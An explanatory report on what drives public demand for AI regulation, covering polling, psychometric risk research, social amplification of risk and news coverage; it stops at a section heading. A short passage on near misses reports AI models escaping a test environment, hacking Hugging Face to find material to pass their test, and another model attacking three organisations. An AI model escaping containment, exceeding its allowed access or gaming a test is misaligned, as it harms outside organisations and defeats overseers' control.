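# What drives public demand for AI regulation in the absence of major incidents

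## What the polls show and what has not yet happened

In most countries where pollsters have asked, more people support than oppose government rules on how companies build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Such rules range from a simple duty to tell customers that a product uses AI to the European Union's AI Act, under which the European Commission can investigate developers and fine them a share of their sales. Safety laws have often followed a disaster, as the American drug law of 1962 followed the birth defects that thalidomide caused. The demand for AI rules has arisen without a disaster of that sort.

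### Three things called demand

People may tell a pollster they want AI regulated, rank the issue above others, or act on it, such as by voting on it, marching or writing to a legislator. One of these can be common among the public while another is rare.

Stated support for AI regulation is very high in the United States. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of adults favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% were against. Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned pollster, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Most Republicans (61%) and most people who love the technology (57%) wanted more. Yet only 21% of the same respondents placed AI among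 the five issues the president and Congress should focus on.

Action is harder to measure and looks smaller still. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a "small group" with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. According to a caption in Gardels's *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026), demonstrators in London marched from OpenAI's offices to those of Meta and Google DeepMind to call for a pause until safety legislation is in place.

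People can sincerely support AI regulation in a poll and still rank it low or do nothing about it. Saying yes to a pollster takes almost no effort. A ranking forces a choice, and someone who wants rules on AI may care more about the price of food. Political action takes time and works only if others join in or a politician listens, so a person who doubts that the government could write good rules has a reason not to act. Such doubt is common. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from several countries and found broad support for regulation, alongside distrust of both technology companies and governments to carry it out alone.

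Researchers know far more about what people think of AI than about what they do about it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) treats thinking, feeling and acting as separate parts of an attitude, none of which translates directly into another. It draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023, the vast majority of which concern beliefs and judgements. The polls are therefore good evidence that large majorities say they want AI regulated, but much weaker evidence that people consider regulation a priority or act on that view.

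### The United States in September 2026

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast, a majority in both parties.

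*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important in the government's approach to AI. About as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, but differed on the environment and competition with other countries.

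None of these questions measures whether respondents want a law. Someone may think AI is moving too fast and hope that companies will slow down voluntarily. Hardly anyone would call human control unimportant when the question mentions no drawback to it. The answers do show that respondents put control and jobs well ahead of innovation. The Quinnipiac question is a better measure of support for regulation because it names a requirement and mentions a drawback, though a vague one.

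Respondents also disagreed on who should act. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democratic Party to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

The reliability of these numbers depends partly on how respondents were chosen. NORC uses probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. It recruits households at random into a standing pool, the AmeriSpeak Panel, and draws each poll's sample from it. In an opt-in survey, people volunteer, often for a small payment, and nobody can calculate how far the volunteers differ from everyone else.

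The poll's margin of sampling error, plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, reflects chance differences in who is sampled. If NORC ran the same poll a hundred times with new samples, a given result would fall within 2.9 points of the true figure for all adults in about 95 of them. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which is 2.1 points for 2,140 people. The published margin is wider mainly because pollsters weight the answers to make the sample match the population on traits such as age and education, which reduces precision. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

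The two-point difference between trust in the Democrats and trust in the Republicans could thus easily be chance, but the 22-point difference between the parties' supporters over the pace of AI could not. Even if the poll had reached only 600 people from each party, the margin of error for each group would be roughly 5.5 points. But margins of error don't account for leading questions, for the kinds of people who refuse to take part, or for respondents who give an opinion they don't have.

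The timing of the interviews may also have raised the figures. The interviews came at the end of a month of alarming public statements from inside the AI companies, including a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and an essay by its chief executive. Franzen (2026) describes these warnings with some impatience in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. They cannot have created the majority, however, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had already interviewed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

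Measuring a change in opinion takes more than one poll. In a panel study, researchers question the same people again months or years later, so they can see who changed their mind. (AmeriSpeak is a panel in another sense, a pool of people from which NORC draws samples.) Pollsters can also put the same question to a fresh sample each time, but this shows only the net change. If support rises from 60% to 66%, six in every hundred people may have moved towards regulation, or twenty may have moved towards it and fourteen away. Both designs are scarce for AI. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes.

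### Other countries

The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is the widest recent collection of international results. Much of it rests on a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries that Ipsos ran in March and April 2025, so it describes opinion before the events of 2026. In that survey, 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose when their products and services use AI, a view that people in all 30 countries shared. Disclosure is a mild demand, but this result is the clearest sign in the chapter that people far beyond the United States want some rule.

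Public demand for AI rules does not depend on dislike of the technology. Across the 30 countries, 59% said that AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said that these products make them nervous, so many people must hold both views. Nor does demand depend on trust in the regulator. Ipsos found that 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia to 39% in Great Britain, 32% in Japan and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all.

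Small differences in wording can change these figures a lot. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, 13 points more than told Ipsos they trusted it to do so *responsibly*. Support for regulation also varies with the question. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic survey covering all 50 American states, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, with "not sure" as an option. Nationally, 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far, and about a third were not sure. People who feared too little regulation outnumbered those who feared too much in every state, but they were not a majority. The figure was 65% for the Annenberg question, which asked about what the government had done so far.

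Question wording can also make regulation the less popular choice. Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or to protect industries that AI may affect through regulation. Overall, 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation, although respondents in South Africa, India and Ireland leaned the other way. The result is weak evidence about support for safety rules, because someone could value medical advances over protecting existing industries and still want AI regulated for safety.

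The Stanford chapter also reports a gap between public and expert opinion. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions about AI, found that where the public and experts disagreed about future capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The public is therefore more pessimistic than experts about AI's effects on society, but tends to expect slower technical progress. This is some evidence against the idea that people want regulation because they expect extremely powerful AI.

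Online surveys make some countries look better than they are, because in poorer countries they reach mostly younger, urban and educated people. The chapter gives the example of the Nigerian respondents in a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a professional services firm. Comparisons between rich countries are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rich and poorer countries, such as Norway and Nigeria.

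### What would count as a major incident

A major incident is an event in which an AI system visibly causes large-scale harm and the public widely blames the system for it. A slow loss of jobs would not qualify, because it is not an event. Neither would a catastrophe that only specialists could trace to an AI system, at least until the public heard of the system's role. Nobody has set a threshold in deaths or money, and probably nobody could, because the idea is political and depends on whether people would recognise the event as an AI disaster.

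AI incidents up to early December 2026 fall into four classes. Everyday harms are the most common. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, after face-recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to security footage of a shoplifter. Such harms are serious for the victim, but newspapers can report them without drawing national attention.

In contested cases, AI was one of several factors and people dispute how much it mattered. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, but federal investigators named the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's safety practices, but prosecutors charged the driver.

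A near miss shows a dangerous capability or a failure of control without large-scale harm. The clearest examples date from the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the models used substantial computing power to find a way to the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test. Anthropic later said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could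 open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

No event yet belongs to the remaining class, large-scale harm that an AI system plainly caused. Cases that involve many deaths or a great deal of money can still fall outside it, because companies, officials and victims disagree about the part that AI played. The public may not sort events this way. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot, or who read in July that an AI had broken out of its test and hacked a company, may think a major incident has already happened.

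### Four explanations

There are four proposed explanations for why so many people want AI regulation, and more than one may be true. The claim that support is wide but weak is about how strong the demand is, not what causes it, so it is compatible with any of the others.

| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI is the kind of risk that frightens people: new, poorly understood, outside their control and possibly catastrophic. | People who see AI in this way want regulation no more than people who do not. |
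| Warnings from researchers and executives, and the news coverage of them, create the demand. | Support was just as high before the warnings multiplied, or is just as high among people who have not heard them. |
| People object to harms they already know, such as scams and lost jobs, and to technology companies they already distrust. | Victims of such harms, and people who distrust the companies, are no keener on rules than anyone else. |
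| Support is wide but weak, and will turn into political pressure only when something goes wrong. | Without a major incident, people rank AI among their chief concerns, vote on it, and stick to their support when they hear what rules would cost. |

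## The view that people respond to the kind of risk AI is

Some psychologists of risk think people judge a danger less by how many it has killed than by whether they chose it, whether they can control it, whether anyone understands it and how bad the worst case could be. A technology can do badly on all of these before it has hurt anyone, which could explain why people want AI regulated before a major incident.

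### Asking people instead of watching them

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known early attempt to measure how much risk a society will accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he estimated the chance of death per hour of activities such as flying, hunting and smoking, and compared it with a rough estimate of the benefit in money. He assumed that society had, over time, reached an acceptable balance between the two, so he treated the risks people lived with as risks they accepted. On that assumption, he estimated that for the same benefit, people accepted about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones they cannot avoid, such as electric power.

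But people may live with a risk because they do not know about it or have no safer product to buy. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues therefore asked 76 people directly, drawn from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, to rate thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. In half of their judgements, the respondents called the present risk too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that they had accepted it. Studying risk by having people put numbers on their own judgements became known as the psychometric paradigm.

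### From nine ratings to two factors

The respondents also rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people who face the risk understand it
- how well science understands it
- how far a careful person can avoid harm
- how new it is
- whether it kills one person at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
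- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They published enough of their numbers to make the method easy to follow.

The researchers first averaged the answers, so each hazard had one number for each quality. Commercial aviation scored 4.49 for dread, compared with 2.84 for the average hazard, and 6.00 for killing many people at once, compared with 3.19.

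Next they looked for correlations between these qualities, where 1 means that two qualities rise and fall together, −1 that they move in opposite directions, and 0 that they are unrelated. Hazards that people dreaded tended to be ones that kill many at once (0.68) and that a careful person cannot avoid (0.70). Hazards that the people facing them understood poorly tended to be new (0.86) and poorly understood by scientists (0.85). Dread was only weakly correlated with how poorly people understood a hazard (−0.19).

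Factor analysis condenses this pattern into a few scores. The first is the weighted sum of the nine qualities that explains as much as possible of the variation between hazards. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains as much as possible of what remains. Together they explained 84% of the variation, and a third would have added only 6 percentage points. Researchers call one score unknown risk, and it gives most weight to being poorly understood, new and slow to take effect. They call the other dread risk, and it gives most weight to dread, lack of control and the power to kill many at once.

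A hazard's score on a factor is Σ*wz* / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each quality and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the hazard's rating differs from the average. Aviation's dread rating is (4.49 − 2.84) / 0.92 = 1.79 standard deviations above average. Multiplied by its weight of 0.90, it contributes 1.61. Killing many at once contributes another 2.11. All nine contributions come to 6.55, and dividing by 3.31, the sum of the squared weights, gives a dread score of about 2.0. The same arithmetic for four of the hazards gives these results:

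| Hazard | Dread (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Obscure to those who face it (1–7) | Dread score | Unknown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.28 | 5.97 | 3.59 | +2.9 | +0.8 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.49 | 6.00 | 2.63 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Food colouring | 2.06 | 2.56 | 5.04 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| Bicycles | 1.61 | 2.33 | 2.22 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

People dread plane crashes even though they think they understand them, but they are calm about food colouring, which they know little about.

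### Dread and the wish for strict rules

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised a larger study of 81 hazards and 18 qualities, which found the same two factors, dread and the unknown, and a weaker one for the number of people exposed. Psychometric surveys also ask how strictly the government should regulate each hazard, as *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* explains. Slovic found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the risk reduced and strictly regulated. The unknown factor mattered much less.

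The number of deaths each hazard caused explained little of this. The Oregon respondents ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the thirty hazards, while a small group of experts, whose judgements closely followed annual deaths, ranked it twentieth. If dread makes people want strict rules, most people could favour regulating AI, as pollsters find, even if it had killed no one.

Perceived risk was less closely linked to wanting action in 2013 than in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked how much safer each hazard would have to become, and told respondents that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action such as legislation. In 1978, the hazards people rated riskier were also the ones they most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in two groups of respondents. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero with thirty hazards. Handguns had the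 highest perceived risk, yet the average respondent found the present level about acceptable. With 75 respondents this is thin evidence, but it shows that people can consider something risky without wanting to restrict it.

### Why small accidents can cause great alarm

Slovic used the same two factors to explain why the public reaction to an accident is often out of proportion to the damage. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the families, because people already understand trains and learn nothing new about them from the wreck. A minor accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country, because people take it as a sign that worse may follow. Slovic called the strength of this warning an accident's signal value, and respondents rated it highest for hazards that scored high on both dread and unknown risk.

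AI has already produced examples. When a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, her death was news around the world, though about a hundred other people probably died on American roads that day. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, the harm was small compared with that of an ordinary large data breach, but the event suggested that a stronger system might do the same with worse results. Near misses of this kind can have some of the political effect of a disaster, but they cannot explain the demand that the Annenberg poll recorded before the summer of 2026.

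### Feelings about risks and benefits

Riskier technologies tend to have greater benefits, since people rarely keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. Yet the riskier people think a technology is, the less beneficial they often think it is. Slovic and his colleagues explain this by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both risk and benefit by their overall good or bad feeling about something. Someone who likes a technology rates its benefits high and its risks low. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested the idea in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). When they told people only about a technology's benefits, many also changed their view of its risks, and when they made people answer quickly, the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit grew stronger.

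People also tend to see AI as less beneficial when they see it as riskier. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 Germans, each of whom rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Statements that seemed riskier also tended to seem less useful (a correlation of −0.52), and people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (−0.64). Benefit weighed about 1.4 times as heavily as risk in respondents' overall verdict on each statement, while how likely they thought the statement was to come true made no significant difference. Gabbiadini (2024) also found that people treat the social risk and the social value of AI as opposites.

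These correlations could also arise because some uses of AI really are both dangerous and not very useful. And if people relied on the affect heuristic alone, those who love AI would see little risk in it and want few rules, but in Navigator's polling most of them wanted more regulation.

### Where AI falls on the scales

For *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on the nine qualities. Generative AI, which they defined with examples such as ChatGPT, was the only one to score high on both dread and unknown risk. The workers also dreaded malware, phishing and identity theft, but felt that they understood them. On Slovic's classic map, nuclear power and gene technology also scored high on both.

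However, the same workers rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven hazards. For every hazard, the people who felt more dread saw more risk, but how unknown the hazard seemed made little difference. Fox-Glassman and Weber even found that, of two equally dreaded hazards, the more obscure one seemed less risky. So AI's newness probably adds little to people's fear of it, and whatever they dread about it matters more.

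The two-factor map looks rough when researchers include more hazards. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI. The nine qualities together predicted 82% of the variation in average riskiness, but they did not divide neatly into dread and unknown. Newness, for instance, was at least as closely associated with the dread-like factor as with the other.

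It is safer, then, to consider each quality separately, and AI's placing on each depends on which AI a person has in mind. The placings below are inferences, not survey ratings. The right-hand column covers the kind of system that some researchers warn about, one that outperforms people at most tasks and that its makers might fail to control.

| Quality | A chatbot in use today | A future, more capable system |
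|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Mostly, for the person using it | No, since nobody could opt out of its effects |
| Avoidable with care | Largely: a user can check answers or stop | Hardly at all |
| Understood by those who face it | Partly, through use | Poorly |
| Understood by science | Partly | Poorly |
| New | Yes, but less so every month | Yes |
| Timing of harm | Often soon, as with a wrong answer | Later, at an unknown date |
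| Scale of harm | Usually one person at a time | Possibly a great many at once |
| Fatal | Rarely | Possibly |

The future system belongs further towards the dreaded or unknown end than a chatbot on nearly every row. Its profile resembles that of nuclear power, while the chatbot's is closer to that of a household appliance, though with some worrying features.

### A billion willing users

More than a billion people now use AI, most of them by choice, so by Starr's reasoning they should tolerate a good deal of risk from it. Familiarity should also make them more tolerant. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers research on AI built for particular tasks, lists familiarity among the main influences on how risky people find AI. If demand for regulation came from the kind of risk AI is, one might expect that demand to fade as people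 got used to the technology.

Demand for regulation need not fade as people get used to AI, because familiarity seems to reduce the sense of unknown risk more than it reduces dread. Between 1978 and 2013, nuclear power fell from an extreme position on unknown risk to tenth of the thirty hazards, but it still had the highest dread score. The two samples were small and differed in kind, so this comparison is only suggestive. If AI follows the same course, people will stop finding it strange but continue to dread it, and dread is the factor that was associated with wanting strict rules. People can also choose whether to use a chatbot, but not whether others use AI on them, as in a scam call with a cloned voice.

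Defenders of the view also reply that people judge chatbots and future systems separately. German respondents in a study by Brauner and colleagues rated the risk of AI very differently depending on its use. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave a risk of −6 to AI as a conversation partner in elderly care, 66 to AI that determines warfare and 67 to AI that supervises private life. Someone could use a chatbot every day and still want laws against these other uses.

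The evidence that people fear future AI in particular is weaker. Respondents rated misuse by criminals the riskiest item on the German list, at 68, and thought it more likely to happen than almost anything else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, participants worried more about job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, even after reading dramatic warnings. People do seem to distinguish the AI they use from the AI they fear, but much of what they fear already exists.

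The reply could also make the theory impossible to test, because no poll could count against it if every calm answer is taken to be about chatbots and every worried one about future systems. A fair test would have the same people rate both chatbots and future systems on the nine scales and check which ratings better predict who wants regulation.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg offers another explanation for why people want rules for technologies they like. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he argued that reactions to a technology depend partly on whether people think they could do without it. In December 1864, weeks after the railway between Stockholm and Malmö opened, a collision at Sandsjö killed seven people. The newspapers argued for months about who was to blame, but nobody demanded an end to railways, which had no good substitute. Swedes who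 answered Sjöberg's surveys thought information technology had no good substitute either, and he expected them to ask for safer technology, not for its removal. This fits AI well, since people who cannot imagine giving it up have more reason to want it safe.

Sjöberg was less successful in predicting that Swedes would demand less protection from computer risks than from nuclear power or genetic engineering. He drew this conclusion from a 1999 national survey in which people saw computer risks as mostly other people's problem, because they felt able to protect themselves. But he also reports that support for rules on smoking and drinking follows the risk people see to *others*, so a hazard that people think mainly threatens others could still attract plenty of support for regulation.

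### What the model explains about individuals

Sjöberg mainly criticises the psychometric studies for averaging everyone's answers before explaining them. These studies commonly account for 60% or more of the variation in perceived risk, but the model explained only about 20% when he analysed individual answers. In *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (1996), he put the figure at perhaps 15% for tolerance of a risk, or demand that someone reduce it. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, from the same year, attributes the model's apparent power to a "statistical illusion".

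Averaging ratings across people can greatly increase the share of variance that the nine qualities explain. Suppose differences between hazards contribute a variance of 1 to the ratings, and differences in how people rate the same hazard contribute a variance of 4. Even if the nine qualities explained the differences between hazards perfectly, they would explain only 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in individual answers. Averaging over 75 people reduces the variance due to people to 4/75, or about 0.05, so the same qualities would explain about 1 / 1.05, or 95%, of the variance in the averages.

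Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The averages can help explain why the public as a whole wants stricter rules for AI than for spray cans, but they explain little about why one person wants AI regulated and another does not. Still, 15% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, which is respectable for survey data, and surveys do find that people who see more risk in AI are readier to support rules. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) also reports that the model's factors explain more about individual participants than researchers had thought.

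Some of what the model leaves out may be differences between people rather than between hazards. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts American adults into groups by how they see AI's risks and benefits, notes that people who fear one technology tend to fear others. Like Slovic, it attributes this to qualities the technologies share, such as novelty and dread. Sjöberg would attribute it to general risk sensitivity, his term for the tendency of some people to worry about almost every risk and others about almost none. If he is right, some of the demand for AI rules comes from people who would want rules for any new technology. He also argued that the nine qualities omit an important one, the sense that a technology tampers with nature, which accounted for most of the opposition to nuclear waste sites. People may well see a machine that imitates a mind as unnatural, though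 his surveys predate such machines.

His objection about cause and effect is more serious because it applies to averages as much as to individuals. Sjöberg thought that dread was probably a consequence of perceived risk. On this view, someone who decides for another reason that AI is dangerous, perhaps after losing work to it or hearing an expert's warning, would then say that they dread it. Dread would still go with the wish for strict regulation, but it would not explain that wish. The 2025 literature review found little systematic research on how perceptions of AI risk form, so surveys of this kind cannot yet settle whether dread is a cause or a consequence. The origin of the dread is especially uncertain for AI because most people have no direct experience of the qualities that would make it dreadful, such as the potential to escape control or harm many people at once. They learn about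 these from researchers, companies, films and the news.

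## The view that warnings and news coverage create the demand

If people learn about AI's dangers second-hand, the demand for rules may depend partly on who talks about those dangers and how often. Two theories from risk research describe how a worry can spread from a few people to the wider public.

### A signal and its ripples

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines why some hazards that experts consider minor cause a public uproar. It cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The radiation that escaped probably killed nobody, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the station, led to stricter rules and increased public opposition to nuclear power. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an accident by the harm it would do, and that calculation would have missed almost all of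 these effects.

To explain such cases, they borrowed the idea of a signal from communications theory. The signal begins with an event or a report, such as a leak or a scientist's finding, and passes through "stations": the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, journalists, campaign groups, opinion leaders, and people's friends and colleagues. Each station leaves out part of the message, interprets the rest, adds its own values and passes on the new version. A signal grows when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it, when the story is dramatic and when it carries strong symbols, such as a mushroom cloud. Dispute can alarm people even if half the experts are reassuring, because it suggests that nobody really understands the hazard.

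People then judge the news with mental shortcuts, side with the groups they belong to, ask whether worse is to come, and may start to avoid a place or a product. Finally, the consequences spread to people whom the hazard never touched. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it. New regulation is another such consequence, and it can start the process again, since parliamentary hearings about AI generate more news coverage of it.

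The same stations can also weaken a signal, which Kasperson and colleagues called attenuation. Their examples were indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and the cancer-causing mould poisons in peanut butter, which were well-documented dangers that interested the American public very little. People need some attenuation because nobody can attend to every risk, but it can also leave them unprotected. Attenuation may even begin with experts. In 1984, when Americans were anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater, the Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes in its work on ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount into the air, but the public heard only about the food and water.

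Kasperson and colleagues did not use "amplification" to mean exaggeration, because they denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. This is hard to square with their opening puzzle, which takes the experts' estimate as the standard. For AI, there is no agreed estimate to use as a standard. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will see the public's calm as years of attenuation, while a sceptic will see amplification in the same polls.

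The framework is also hard to refute, since it allows for a signal to grow or to fade. Its authors called it "fledgling" and hoped that a later theory would explain which risks grow and why. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) still describes it as a conceptual framework. A useful test therefore has to examine one link at a time, such as that between newspaper coverage and readers' opinions.

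### How a fear can feed on itself

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) offered a more specific mechanism based on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Each person who voices a fear makes it easier for others to call to mind, so more of them find it plausible and voice it too. Kuran and Sunstein gave two reasons why people join in. Some know little about the matter and take other people's opinions as evidence. Others want approval, or at least want to avoid looking callous or foolish.

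Economists have a simple model of the first motive. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each person in turn gets a private hint that is right two times out of three. Each person hears the earlier verdicts, but not the hints behind them, and then announces their own. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own hint. If the first two people say "dangerous", the third should agree even with a hint that the chemical is safe, because the first two hints multiply the odds of danger by 2 × 2 and the third halves them, which leaves odds of two to one. Everyone after that faces the same odds. If the chemical is safe, the chance that the group settles on "dangerous" is (1/3)² / ((1/3)² + (2/3)²), or one in five, however many people join in and even though each of them reasons correctly.

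Kuran and Sunstein illustrated both motives with an imaginary resident of Love Canal, the neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a buried chemical dump became a national scandal in 1978. At first she thinks the press is overreacting, and she finds neighbours and editorials that agree with her. As the alarm grows, she meets fewer people who will say so. She wonders whether she has missed something obvious, feels pressure to conform, and eventually joins in, leaving the remaining sceptics with one fewer ally.

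Campaigners can deliberately start a cascade by publicising a striking case or giving selected facts to a journalist. Kuran and Sunstein called people who do this availability entrepreneurs. The term covers companies and officials as well as activists. It does not imply dishonesty, since many entrepreneurs believe their own warnings, partly because everyone around them does. A cascade is not always harmful, as it can alert the public to a real problem it has ignored. The same process in reverse can hide a serious danger, when people who worry about it keep quiet for fear of seeming fanatical.

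Organisations on both sides try to shape public opinion of AI, from groups that warn of extinction to companies that advertise cures for cancer. Most people know little about how the technology works, so they have reason to rely on other people's opinions. The wish for approval probably explains less of the poll results, because many respondents answer alone at a screen and people who like AI can usually say so without embarrassment.

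### The extinction warning of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it. No accident had prompted the statement, so any public concern it raised came from the warning itself.

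The signatories gave the statement unusual force. Kasperson and colleagues had observed that people pay attention to independent scientists and discount an industry's press releases, but here an industry was warning people about its own product. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, had left Google at the start of that month to speak freely about the dangers. The 1988 list of events likely to alarm the public included resignations "in conscience", because they suggest that managers are hiding something.

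Officials took up the warning quickly. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how societies should assess such risks, notes that extinction from AI came up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a president's speech to the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Some publications played the warning down. The journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the harms AI was already causing. A week later, the *Washington Post* published an article treating the danger as purely hypothetical.

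In about six months, a single sentence had helped bring an unprecedented danger to the attention of heads of government. The framework describes this well. But the people involved were mostly scientists, journalists and officials, and the episode does not show that the general public became afraid.

### More news, and darker news

News about AI had multiplied before the statement appeared. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The articles came from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

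The tone also became darker. The researchers used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a crime, and counted the labels related to danger. The share of articles with at least one such label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it, or from about 50 articles a month to 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 a month after the launch, so more than four-fifths of the increase came from growth in the total amount of AI news.

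A sentence can be labelled as being about danger when it describes AI that catches criminals, so two people also read 200 of the labelled sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the launch (35% by one reader's count and 31% by the other's) and about two-thirds afterwards (64% and 67.5%). Much of the change came from particular abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Mentions of vague threats from AI in general roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sentences. The articles stop on 31 May 2023, within days of the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have caused the change.

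Coverage on Singapore's news sites started out more positive but shifted in the same direction. *Exploring AI identity* (2025), an analysis of 336 articles about chatbots and similar systems, found that they focused mostly on benefits but discussed risk, regulation and conflict more after ChatGPT's release.

Alarming news about AI did increase. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that it changed anyone's mind, and public interest could have driven the coverage instead, since Google searches for AI rose sharply in the same months and editors notice what people want to read.

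### What readers took from it

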